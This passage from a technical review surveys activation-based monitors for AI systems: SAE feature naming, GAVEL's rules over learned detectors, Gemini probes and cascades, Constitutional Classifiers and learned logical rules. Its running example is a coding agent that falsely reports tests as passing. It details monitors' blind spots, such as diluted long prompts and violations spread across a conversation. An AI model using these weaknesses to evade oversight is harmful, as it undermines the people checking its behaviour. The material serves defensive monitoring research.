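The second policy, π0.5, almost never succeeded once features chosen by either kind of ranking were removed from the network that produces its arm movements, so the event scores gave no advantage there. Removing features chosen for one task also harmed performance on another about as much. A feature that changes during a grasp may therefore be part of something the arm needs for every movement, and Jin and colleagues say the meaning of individual features remains unclear. Their method also misses events that leave the arm's path unchanged, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

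MIND has stricter requirements for naming a feature. Ahmed and colleagues fix a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". For each feature, a program tries thresholds of 0, 10%, 20% and 30% of the highest value the feature reached in training. A concept can become the feature's name if the feature fires at least 50 times, the concept is true on at least 90% of those firings (the precision), and the feature fires on at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true (the recall). If several combinations of concept and threshold qualify, the program picks the one with the highest recall. The name is confirmed only if it meets the same standards on new attempts.

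An engineer could use this procedure for event f. Suppose a "failing test" feature has a highest value of 8.0, and f is known to be true at 1,000 tokens in the data. The search might look like this, with invented counts.

| Threshold | Firings | Correct firings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 540 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1.6 | 200 | 186 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
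| 2.4 | 90 | 88 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

The rule selects 1.6. At that value, the feature is nearly always right when it fires, but it misses 81% of the tokens it should cover. Taking the maximum over a step recovers some of these, since one firing per step is enough.

### How well the names hold up

Even feature names chosen this strictly were less reliable on new attempts. The median precision per concept was between 0.88 and 1.00 for OpenVLA, about 0.75 for the LingBot-VLA policy, and between 0.62 and 0.85 for π0.5 in simulation. On a physical robot, features named for holding a pot's lid fired briefly in attempts where the robot never grasped the lid. Descriptions that nobody has tested on new data are probably less reliable still.

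A second problem is that one concept often has several features. When a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several narrow ones, researchers call it feature splitting. "Failing test" might become separate features for failed assertions, missing modules and timeouts, and an engineer who finds only the first misses the other two. MIND's monitor for π0.5 reads 4,425 named features for 31 concepts, or about 143 per concept, but this overstates the problem because the total combines six SAEs from different places in the network. In a single SAE on the physical robot, 24 features with confirmed names covered 11 concepts. These counts do not show whether the features for a concept cover different cases or mostly fire together.

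Ahmed and colleagues also tested what the features do by holding one at a high value while the policy ran. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movements, and both exceptions were for moving down. On one group of tasks, a single feature raised the share of downward steps from 34% to 68%, while pushing along all the features with that name together raised it to 100%. In π0.5, one feature pushed the arm opposite to the direction it was named for, but it still predicted movement in the named direction, which is what matters for a monitor.

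A third problem, called absorption, is that a general feature fails to fire on cases covered by a more specific one. This results from how SAEs are trained. The objective that Ahmed and colleagues use includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the active features' values. Suppose an activation contains "failing test" with strength 3 and "Python" with strength 2, in perpendicular directions. With two separate features, the sum is 3 + 2 = 5. With a single "failing Python test" feature that points along their combination, it is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. If such cases are common, training favours the single feature, and the general one no longer fires on failing Python tests. The general feature is still described as "failing test", and the examples that people inspect still fit that description because they include only cases where it fires.

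The robot studies measured silence without separating absorption from its other causes. For LingBot-VLA, there were 74 concepts to name on each of two tasks. Two SAEs differing only in their random starting values had confirmed names for 37 and 39 of them on the first task, and for 16 and 23 on the second. The network may still represent the missing concepts. On a cup-stacking task with the physical robot, plain probes read the concepts from π0.5's vision-language network with a median AUC of 0.992, but SAE features at the last instruction token in that network had confirmed names for only six.

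The features may leave out some information the system uses. Jin and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer of OpenVLA, and it reproduced 99.9% of the variation in the activations. When they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the policy's success rate fell from 68% to zero. The remaining 0.1% evidently contained something the robot needed, and no condition on the features can refer to it.

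### From named features to an alarm

MIND's monitor learns what successful and failed attempts look like and raises an alarm when an attempt resembles a failure. It does not check a written rule, so its alerts are closer in meaning to PrefixGuard's than to alerts that a specification has been violated.

For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is on now, how often it was on during the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. In the basic version, a logistic classifier gives each of these numbers a weight and adds them up. The score's distance from that of an average successful frame is therefore a sum of separate contributions:

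s − s̄ = Σ_j w_j (z_j − z̄_j)

Here z_j is one of the recorded numbers, z̄_j is its average over successful frames and w_j is its weight. Suppose "bowl grasped" is usually on for 60% of recent frames at this stage of a task, but this time it has been on for none, and its weight is −2. It then contributes −2 × (0 − 0.6) = 1.2 to the score. Adding up each concept's contributions shows which concepts led to the alarm.

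The named features detected failures about as well as the full activations. For π0.5 in simulation, a monitor on the named features had an AUC of 0.991, against 0.988 for one on the full activations, a difference well within the margin of error. It caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for the monitor on the full activations. This result came from a version based on decision trees, to which the simple sum does not apply. On the physical robot, the main monitors of both kinds had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.74, with margins of error that included chance performance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to operators stopping the robot about two seconds after something went wrong.

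Named features were less useful for explaining failures. A language model diagnosed OpenVLA's failures from the record of named features alone and got the type right in 15 of 48 cases. A fixed rule applied to the same record got 16 right. The list of concepts lacked the stages needed to tell some failures apart, so it made little difference whether the language model or the rule made the diagnosis.

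MIND's diagnoses also depend on which features are inactive. If the feature for "gripper near the bowl" stays off while "gripper closing next" is on, MIND's diagnosis is that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. This inference is sound only if someone has measured the inactive feature's recall and found it high, because a feature can be given a label even if it fires on as few as 5% of the relevant cases. VIGIL doesn't have this problem because its log is complete, so an event missing from the log did not happen.

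### Inspection and revision at the cost of coverage

The main benefit of a hand-written mapping is that people can read and correct it. If the monitor flags an honest agent, a reviewer can see that feature A reached 5.2 on a network error and that feature C stayed off. The engineer can then change one threshold or add one exclusion, without retraining anything or affecting other events, and run the new version on stored activations the same day. Correcting a probe usually means collecting more examples and retraining it, which can change its output on cases it previously got right.

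These revisions can only use features the SAE has. If a new testing tool reports failures as "not ok" and no feature responds to that phrase, the engineer can't write a condition for it. A new SAE can also change which names are available. In OpenVLA, two SAEs with different random starts shared 81–83% of their named features, and 73% of the shared ones had the same name in both. Replacing the SAE therefore means checking every condition again, much like retesting a retrained probe.

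For the test rule, hand-written conditions suit events p and r. A condition on SAE features can be a useful first version for f. With a precision of 0.93, most of its detections are worth reviewing, and they can serve as examples for training a better detector. But if it recognises only a fifth of registered failures, it misses four out of five false reports of success, and the absence of an alert is only weak evidence that the agent followed the rule.

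## Training event detectors and writing rules over them

When no SAE feature covers an event well enough, an engineer can train a detector for it and still write the rules by hand. GAVEL, which Rozenfeld and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, works this way. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have tested similar detectors at commercial scale, but only to classify misuse, without rules about the order of events.

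### From example sentences to a detector

Rozenfeld and colleagues define 23 events, which they call "cognitive elements". Each element is a pattern in the activations that a classifier has learned to recognise.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the user | 7 | buy, click or enter, provide or give |
| Tasks | 3 | create content, build trust, write a database query |
| Behaviour of the model | 6 | threaten, engage emotionally, masquerade as human |
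| Topics | 7 | taxation, personal information, payment tools |

For an element such as "threaten", the training data come from four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes 300 short examples, such as a warning that the reader will regret not paying.
2. The monitored model receives each example after the instruction "Think about making threats while revising the following".
3. While the model writes its revision, software records the activations for every new token.
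4. These activations become training examples with the label "threaten".

The instruction in step 2 matters because a model that just reads a threatening sentence produces activations that match the element only weakly. Naming the element gave better detectors than feeding in the sentence alone or asking for a revision without saying what to think about. The model doesn't get this instruction in use, so a detector trained on activations from a model told to think about threats has to work when a model makes a threat in a conversation.

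The main parts of each layer in a language model are attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that then processes each token separately. GAVEL takes each token's attention output from consecutive middle and later layers and joins these vectors end to end. With 14 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, each token gets a vector of 57,344 numbers.

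GAVEL's average recall over nine kinds of misuse was 95.5% with attention outputs and 82.3% with values from the MLPs. Much of this gap comes from racist content, where recall was 100% with attention outputs and 31% with MLP values. Without that category, the averages are 95.0% and 88.8%. The false-alarm rates are stronger evidence for using attention outputs. On a set of harmless data, the rate was 1.0% with attention outputs and 20.4% with MLP values.

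The detector is a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier input forward as it moves through the text. It reads five tokens at a time and outputs 23 values between 0 and 1, one per element. The values don't have to add up to 1, so the detector can report several elements at once.

Each of the detector's training examples is labelled for only one element. A threat about unpaid tax, written as an example of "threaten", therefore counts as an example without "taxation", even though it is about tax. Rozenfeld and colleagues accept this mislabelling because single labels let teams share and add elements without collecting examples of every combination. The trained detector still found several elements at the same token in 54% of dialogues, but this figure doesn't show how often the overlaps were real.

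### The phishing rule on an invented email

The rules don't use the detector's values directly. GAVEL keeps a presence vector with one entry per element, which is 1 if the detector has found the element anywhere in the current window:

s_t[c] = 1 if the value for c exceeded its threshold at any token from t − N + 1 to t, and 0 otherwise

Here N is the length of the window in tokens. A rule is a Boolean formula over these entries. The one for phishing, which means tricking people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information, is

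c8 ∧ (c2 ∨ c6 ∨ c20)

where c8 is "create content", c2 is an instruction to click or enter something, c6 is an instruction to provide something, and c20 is the topic of personal information.

Suppose a user asks for an email to a bank's customers, and every threshold is 0.5. The detector's values below are invented.

| Text the model writes | c2 | c6 | c8 | c20 | Presence of c2, c6, c8, c20 | Rule |
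|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Here is a draft email: | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 ∧ (0 ∨ 0 ∨ 0) = 0 |
| Your account is now locked. | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 ∧ (0 ∨ 0 ∨ 0) = 0 |
| Click the link below | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 ∧ (1 ∨ 0 ∨ 0) = 1 |
| to restore your access. | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 ∧ (1 ∨ 0 ∨ 0) = 1 |

The rule fires at the third line. At the fourth, all the values are below the threshold, but the presence vector keeps the earlier 1s, so the rule stays true. A reviewer can see that c2 and c8 caused the alert and which words triggered them.

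A bookshop might also ask for a newsletter that ends "Click here to see our new titles". The same two elements would occur, and the rule would fire again, because its formula does not distinguish deception from ordinary marketing. GAVEL's rule for election propaganda, which combines "create content" with the topic of electoral politics, would likewise flag a neutral article about how votes are counted. Perfect detectors would not prevent either false alarm, because the rules themselves are too broad.

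Linking words to the right event also remains a problem. The paper's readable version of the phishing rule gives the second instruction, c6, as "grant", but c6 stands for "provide or give", and "grant or approve" is c5.

Correcting such a rule requires no retraining if the detector already covers the elements it needs, but adding "impersonates an organisation" to the phishing rule would require new example sentences and a retrained classifier. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend that a team first pick a concrete kind of misuse, such as a financial scam by telephone, then define the few elements that characterise it, and then write the rule. Elements that are too narrow make the rules long, while elements that are too broad bring back the false alarms the method is meant to avoid.

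For rules that join elements with "and", GAVEL can also produce a score, the geometric mean of the elements' values. Values of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses the smaller value for "and", which would give 0.4. The geometric mean lets a strong detection partly make up for a weak one, so the two scores need different thresholds.

### How well GAVEL detected misuse

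Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and three types of scam. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations containing the misuse and 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The harmless conversations for racism, for example, included questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups. The researchers used 50 of the 150 misuse conversations for each kind to set thresholds. Conversations had 7 to 18 exchanges.

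The closest competitor was a classifier trained on the same kind of activations to recognise the nine categories directly, with no elements or rules in between. The table gives results for Mistral-7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse conversations that the monitor flags and the share of harmless ones that it lets through. The last two rows use 1,000 ordinary conversations from two existing datasets.

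| Measure | GAVEL | Classifier for whole categories |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average balanced accuracy | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| False alarms on related harmless conversations | under 1% | 7% |
| False alarms on UltraChat | 8.8% | 3% |
| False alarms on DialogueSum | 0.8% | 0% |

GAVEL did better on conversations written for the test than on ordinary ones. It wrongly flagged 8.8% of UltraChat conversations, which would mean 88,000 false alarms a day for a service with a million such conversations daily. The broad phishing and election rules may explain some of these false alarms, since users often ask chatbots to write things.

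GAVEL's lead in the averages came mostly from phishing, where its balanced accuracy was 0.97 against 0.82, and from elections, with 0.98 against 0.75. The simpler classifier did better on tax scams and on SQL injection, an attack that inserts malicious commands into a database query. That classifier was trained on 9,000 harmful conversations and no harmless ones. GAVEL's detectors need no harmless examples either, but most teams training a misuse classifier would include some, and such a classifier would be harder to beat.

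Rules that combine elements can avoid false alarms. In a harmless tutorial on SQL, the language for querying databases, the assistant mentioned that a badly formed query might return arbitrary results. Every comparison method flagged the conversation. GAVEL did not, because its rule for SQL injection triggers only when the model both writes a query and uses faulty syntax.

All the activation-based results are probably better in this test than they would be in live use, for two reasons. The training sentences and test conversations share a style because GPT-4.1 wrote both. GPT-4.1 also wrote the assistant's side of each conversation, so the detectors read Mistral-7B's activations while it processed another model's words.

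The results on the nine categories give little reason to read activations instead of text, because GPT-4, which saw only the text and a description of what to look for, performed about as well as GAVEL. The case for activations is stronger on a further set of conversations in which a model gave medical advice while covertly promoting a particular service. GAVEL's rule required the topic of healthcare, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role play. It caught 73% of 250 such conversations and raised one false alarm on 100 harmless ones. GPT-4 caught 24% and raised no false alarms.

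GAVEL slowed Mistral-7B by less than 1%, adding 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 it took per token. Writing the elements and rules takes more effort than running them, so Rozenfeld and colleagues built a tool in which language models draft both, along with the example sentences, from a description of the misuse. On samples from three existing safety benchmarks, the tool's detectors and rules had a recall of between 76% and 98%. The team reported no false-alarm rates for these tests, so the high recall could partly reflect rules that flag too much.

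### What a window over the whole conversation loses

In the experiments, the window usually covered the entire conversation. Suppose a model writes a birthday poem in its second reply, and in its thirtieth explains how to change a phone's settings, starting with "Click Privacy". The poem sets c8 to 1 and the instruction sets c2 to 1, so the phishing rule fires, although the two replies are unrelated. A 500-token window would have dropped the poem long before then.

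None of the nine rules contains a "not", so with a window that never drops anything, a rule that has fired stays true until the conversation ends. Each further token can only increase the chance of a false alarm, so long conversations are the most likely to be flagged, whatever they are about.

A short window can miss a violation whose parts are spread out. The rule for romance scams requires three things: emotional engagement; a payment method or an instruction such as "buy" or "send"; and trust-building or posing as a human. A patient scammer can spread these over many hours. The engineer therefore has to choose a window for each rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues mention shorter and adaptive windows as possibilities and leave violations that develop over time to future work.

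The coding agent's test rule depends on the order of events, which the presence vector does not record. But GAVEL loses the order only when it merges the detector's outputs into one vector. Before that step, there is a set of elements for every five tokens, which is already an event trace. A monitor could check a past-time rule on it, for instance

always (c21 → ¬once c12)

which forbids any mention of payment tools (c21) once the model has made a threat (c12). Such a rule would depend on the detector finding elements at the right time as well as in the right conversation, which GAVEL's evaluation doesn't measure.

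### Turning token scores into one decision

A window that records whether an element has ever appeared is one way to combine results from many tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several others in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes use activations from a middle layer of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect whether a user's prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, and each probe combines its token scores into one result for the whole prompt.

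In the formulas below, x_j is the activation at token j of n, and y_j is a small network's output for x_j. The vectors w, q and v come from training. An attention or MultiMax probe has several heads, each with its own q_h and v_h, and sums their outputs.

- **Mean:** (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j
- **Moving average:** the largest E_j, where E_j = 0.5 (w·x_j) + 0.5 E_{j−1} and E_0 = 0
- **Attention:** Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j)(v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) ]
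- **MultiMax:** Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)
- **Rolling window**, for one head: the largest value over all t of Σ a_j (v·y_j) / Σ a_j, where a_j = exp(q·y_j) and j runs over the ten tokens ending at t

Kramár and colleagues credit the moving average to earlier work at Anthropic. The attention formula extends the attention pooling that Kantamneni and colleagues used.

An invented example shows how the formulas differ. Suppose a harmful passage has 200 tokens, each with a score of 6 and an attention weight of 148. Every other token has a score of −1 and a weight of 1. A prompt counts as harmful if the formula gives a result above 0. The last column shows the results for a harmless prompt in which one token, with a weight of 1, gets a score of 8 by mistake.

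| Formula | Harmful passage in 400 tokens | Same passage in 900,000 tokens | One stray score in 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention, one head | 6.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Moving average | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| MultiMax, one head | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Rolling window | 6.0 | 6.0 | −0.1 |

As with SAE features, averaging hides a short harmful passage, and a maximum such as MultiMax reacts to a single stray token. Weighting the average by attention helps, but even a weight of 148 is too small here, because the harmful tokens make up only about 3% of the total weight. The rolling window avoids both errors in this example, but it too would raise a false alarm if the stray token had a high attention weight.

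### Probes trained on short prompts and used on long ones

Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests. They used short prompts to train most of their probes and to set the thresholds. They made the long prompts by combining requests with large amounts of code, placing harmful requests at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

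| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

On short prompts, the attention probe missed only 10% of attacks, so a test without long inputs would not have revealed the problem. MultiMax was unstable and prone to false alarms. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

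The last row shows that an attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on them, but this made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the processors' memory, so software has to keep moving them in and out. The rolling window gives most of the benefit without that expense, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

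They also had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, try about 2,500 probe designs. Its best designs used maxima much like MultiMax, and their test results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the rolling window. The choice of design affected test error far more than the random starting point for training did. Moving from the mean probe to the best design lowered the typical error from 0.064 to 0.025, while picking the best of 100 starting points for a given design usually lowered it by about 0.003.

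Event f has the same problem with length. An engineer might train a probe on test outputs of a few hundred tokens, where an error message takes up much of the text. In a large project, the output may run to 50,000 tokens with one traceback in the middle. A probe that averages over the whole output would probably miss the traceback, while one with a rolling window would have a fair chance of catching it. But training and use differ in more than length, and the rolling-window probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns.

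### Consulting a language model on uncertain cases

A probe takes so little compute that a monitor can also run a slower, more accurate classifier on some prompts. Kramár and colleagues built such a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The monitor passes a prompt if the probe's score is at or below τ₁ and flags it if the score is at or above τ₂. If the score falls between the two, a language model classifies the prompt.

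With thresholds of −2 and 4, for example, the monitor would pass a prompt with a score of −3 and flag one with a score of 5. It would send a prompt with a score of 1 to the language model, whose output alone would determine whether the prompt is flagged.

When about 8% of prompts were sent on to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade costing about one-fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash. The error is a weighted average in which false alarms on everyday prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy.

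Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in its public Gemini services. This is evidence that trained detectors can run at that scale, but the probes classify misuse prompts and do not check temporal rules. The study covers only what users send to the model and does not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a response.

The cascade can save even more calls for a temporal rule. If the probe's result for f is uncertain, the monitor can mark the step as uncertain and wait. If a test run then passes, it clears any earlier failure, so the monitor no longer needs to resolve that step. The monitor has to call the language model only if the agent tries to report success while a step is still marked uncertain. The call delays the report by a second or two, but most uncertain steps in a long debugging session never require one.

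### A written constitution as training data

GAVEL's rules remain visible while the monitor runs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, instead uses written rules to produce training data for a classifier. The rules form a "constitution", which consists of two plain-English lists, one of harmful kinds of content and one of harmless kinds. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes "purifying restricted chemicals" and the harmless list includes "explaining high-school chemistry".

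A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes questions for every category, then a harmful and a harmless answer to each question. A second model removes any refusals. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, producing a large set of labelled conversations. Sharma and colleagues used these conversations to fine-tune language models as classifiers and pointed out that the same data could also train linear probes. They consider the harmless list essential, because without it the classifier refuses too many legitimate requests.

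In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. About a quarter of the data was enough. The probe had to score each response while the model was still writing it, but the labels covered whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often begins with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless.

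Their solution has two parts. They first average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives z̄_t at token t and smooths out isolated spikes. They then weight the penalty at each token by how harmful the probe currently rates the text:

loss = Σ_t w_t · penalty(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k)

Here y is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and σ is the logistic function. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the probe assigned to the correct label.

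Suppose the smoothed scores at three points are −3, −1 and 2. The weights are then 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.6%.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Harmless | 0.83 | 2.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, low scores at the start add almost nothing to the loss, so the probe's scores can stay low until the harm appears. If the exchange is harmless, a single high score dominates the loss, which is appropriate because in use a single alarm would stop the response. The averaging and the weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. A detector for f could use the same loss if its labels show which runs contain a registered failure but not where in the text the agent registers it.

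In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score keeps both opinions:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the result is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15. Google DeepMind's cascade would have used the language model's answer alone. Keeping the probe's score makes sense here because Cunningham and colleagues found that it differed more from the fine-tuned classifiers' scores than those scores differed from each other.

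During December 2025, Anthropic ran the system alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system added about 1% to the computation required. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate cannot have been much above 0.05%, far below GAVEL's 8.8% on UltraChat. The tasks are different, but the gap suggests how much large amounts of harmless training data can improve a detector. The live test does not measure recall, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the traffic contained.

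The drawback of this approach is that the written rules are no longer part of the running monitor. Each alert comes with a score, but a reviewer cannot trace it to a line of the constitution the way they can trace a GAVEL alert to c2 and c8. Changing a line requires generating new data and training again.

For the test rule, the engineer can combine the two approaches by keeping the temporal formula and using a small constitution to train the detector for f.

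| Counts as f | Does not count as f |
|---|---|
| the latest output shows a failed assertion | an old bug report mentions a failed test |
| a script prints an error but exits normally | the agent plans what to do if a test fails |
| a test in the latest run times out | the output ends with "0 failed" |

A language model could write hundreds of test outputs for each line, and the monitored model would process them to produce activations. The second column supplies the cases that GAVEL's procedure leaves out. Instructing the model to think about failing tests would probably produce similar activations for an old bug report and a new failure. The labels still describe what the output shows rather than whether the agent registered it, so the engineer also needs runs in which the two differ. If the team later decides that timeouts should not count, it moves the timeout line to the second column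 and retrains the probe without changing the formula.

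## Learning the events and the rules from data

GAVEL learns its detectors from data, but people write its rules. Sometimes people can recognise a bad run afterwards but cannot say in advance what distinguishes it. An algorithm can then look for the rule in labelled examples, and it can also create the event alphabet. The engineer does not have to write the rule or the alphabet, but does have to work out what the rule and the symbols mean.

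### Finding a Boolean condition over SAE features

An engineer could write a condition for event f by hand, such as "A and B and not C" over SAE features. GateWatch, by Spanioli and David, finds such conditions from labelled texts. It reads SAE features from all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and turns each feature into three yes-or-no values: whether it fires at the last token, whether it fires anywhere in the text, and whether it fires at least twice. If b means "the feature fires at this token", the three values correspond to the past-time formulas b, "once b" and "once (b and previously once b)". The monitor can therefore update them token by token without storing any activations. "Once b" stays true after the feature first fires, so a detector for f would have to clear it before each new test result.

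This gives about two million candidate values. GateWatch ranks each one by how differently it behaves in the two classes:

|P(b = 1 | y = 1) − P(b = 1 | y = 0)|

Here y is the label. A value that is true for 70% of the outputs with a registered failure and 10% of the others scores 0.6. GateWatch keeps only the highest-ranked values, so it can discard ones that are useful only in combination. For example, suppose the label is "the exit code and the printed output disagree", as when a script suppresses an error. One feature fires when the exit code indicates success, and another fires when the printed output does. If each fires in half of the examples of both classes, both score 0, even though the label is true exactly when only one of them fires.

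GateWatch has three ways to build a rule from the values it keeps, including Search and Train. Search tries many formulas made of "and", "or", "not" and "exactly one of", and favours short ones. Train starts with a network in which each position holds a weighted mixture of all 16 possible two-input gates. After training, it keeps the gate with the largest weight in each position.

Compile starts from an ordinary logistic classifier. Suppose b₁ is "error message", b₂ is "failed assertion" and b₃ is "old document", with weights 1.9, 2.2 and −1.8 and a bias of −1.2. The classifier answers "yes" when the total is at least 0. Rounding gives 2, 2, −2 and −1. Software for designing computer chips then converts the rounded sum into logic gates with exactly the same answers:

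(b₁ and b₂) or ((b₁ or b₂) and not b₃)

This rule has four gates, because GateWatch doesn't count "not" as a gate. To shorten it, GateWatch tries replacing each gate with 0, 1 or one of the gate's inputs, and favours replacements that reduce accuracy on validation data only slightly. Replacing "b₁ and b₂" with 0 leaves "(b₁ or b₂) and not b₃", which has two gates. The two rules disagree only when all three features fire. If that is rare in the validation data, the shorter rule is about as accurate there, but it misses a new failure that appears beside an old bug report.

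Spanioli and David tested GateWatch on 24 of the classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used. Each rule had at most five gates, and for most tasks the system had 924 examples for building rules and 100 for choosing among them. The table gives mean accuracy on test data. The GateWatch rows are for rules found by Search, which did best on average.

| Classifier | What it reads | Accuracy |
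|---|---|---|
| Best plain probe | layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Probe on all 16,384 SAE features | layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch | layer 20, last token | 74.02% |
| GateWatch | all layers, last token | 78.54% |
| GateWatch | all layers, all tokens | 80.49% |

The rules in the last row use an average of only 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. They score 1.17 points below the SAE probes, which is within the margin of error, but the gap is 7.64 points when rules and probes read the same inputs. Giving the rules access to every layer and token therefore closes most of the gap. The SAE probes might also improve with that access, but the comparison does not test this.

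Most of the loss comes from keeping so few features. Logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks scored between 80.4% and 80.6% when Spanioli and David gave them the same few features. On a task about sadness in tweets, 95% of the examples had the same eight selected values as an example with the opposite label, so no rule using only those values could classify both correctly.

The small rules were 2.57 points better than the SAE probes on 13 tasks that depend on which concepts a text contains, such as spam detection, but 5.58 points worse on 11 tasks that depend on relations, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing. Recognising an error message depends on concepts, but deciding whether it belongs to the latest test run is closer to a relational task, so a rule of this size may confuse old failures with new ones.

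### Looking for shortcuts in a readable rule

A classifier can predict the right labels by relying on a shortcut, a pattern that happens to correlate with the label in one dataset. Spanioli and David say in their introduction that GateWatch's rules revealed such shortcuts, but they name none in their section on reading the rules. Their appendix lists the features behind several rules, and some of these features may be shortcuts.

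One rule classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical with 80.0% accuracy. Two of its three features have descriptions unrelated to grammar, one about financial and scientific results and the other about legal terms. Another rule predicts whether a passage answers a question. Its features include ones described as responding to intellectual property, social activism and emergencies.

These rules may rely on topics that happen to be common in one class, or the features' automatic descriptions may be wrong. An engineer can check for both problems by rewriting a sentence about company profits as one about cooking, with the same grammar. If the rule's output changes, the rule relies on the topic. If the "finance" feature fires on both versions, its description is probably wrong.

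Accuracy can also be misleading on the task of recognising AI-written text, where 98.8% of the test examples belong to one class. The GateWatch rules built by Search and Compile all scored 98.84%, about what a rule would score by always predicting that class. This task is among the ten on which GateWatch matched or beat the SAE probe.

Such checks are practical because the rules are small. An SAE probe in the same comparison used 265 features on average, and few people would look up that many descriptions. GateWatch could draft a condition for event f in this way, and the engineer could then remove any feature that reflects only the projects in the training data.

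### States built from activations

GateWatch's conditions ignore the order in which features fire. Other researchers group activations into states and estimate how a model moves between them as it reads or writes. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to do this with language models. It records the outputs of a model's layers, reduces them to fewer dimensions, divides the result into states and estimates the probability of each transition. It then attaches a measure of quality, such as truthfulness, to the resulting model of states.

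LUNA detected adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to cause errors, with an AUC of up to 0.83. Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings, and the results depended heavily on how they reduced the activations and divided them into states.

Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*, object that LUNA needs between hundreds and millions of states because it tries to model everything in the activations. ReGA uses between 8 and 64 states by concentrating on safety. With its standard settings, it works as follows:

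1. Record the activations at the model's middle layer for 640 texts: 256 harmless requests and 256 harmless conversations, plus 64 harmful examples of each kind.
2. Find the eight directions along which these activations vary most, and describe each activation by its position along them.
3. Group the positions into 32 clusters. Each cluster is a state.
4. Give each state i a score u(i), the share of its texts that are harmless.
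5. Give each transition from state i to state j a score v(i, j). This is the share of moves out of i that lead to j, counted in harmless texts only.
6. Score a new text by adding u for its last three states and v for the two transitions between them. Treat the text as harmful if the total is below a threshold.

Step 2 does not use the labels, so the directions reflect safety only to the extent that safety is one of the main differences between the 640 texts. They may also reflect subject, length or style.

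A small example has two directions and three states, with centres at (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1). An activation at (−1.5, −0.5) is 3.5 from the first centre, 2.1 from the second and 0.7 from the third, so it belongs to state 3. Suppose the training texts give these scores:

| State | u | v to state 1 | v to state 2 | v to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
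| 3 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 2.5, four texts would get these results:

| Last three states | Sum of u | Sum of v | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.7 | 1.60 | 4.30 | harmless |
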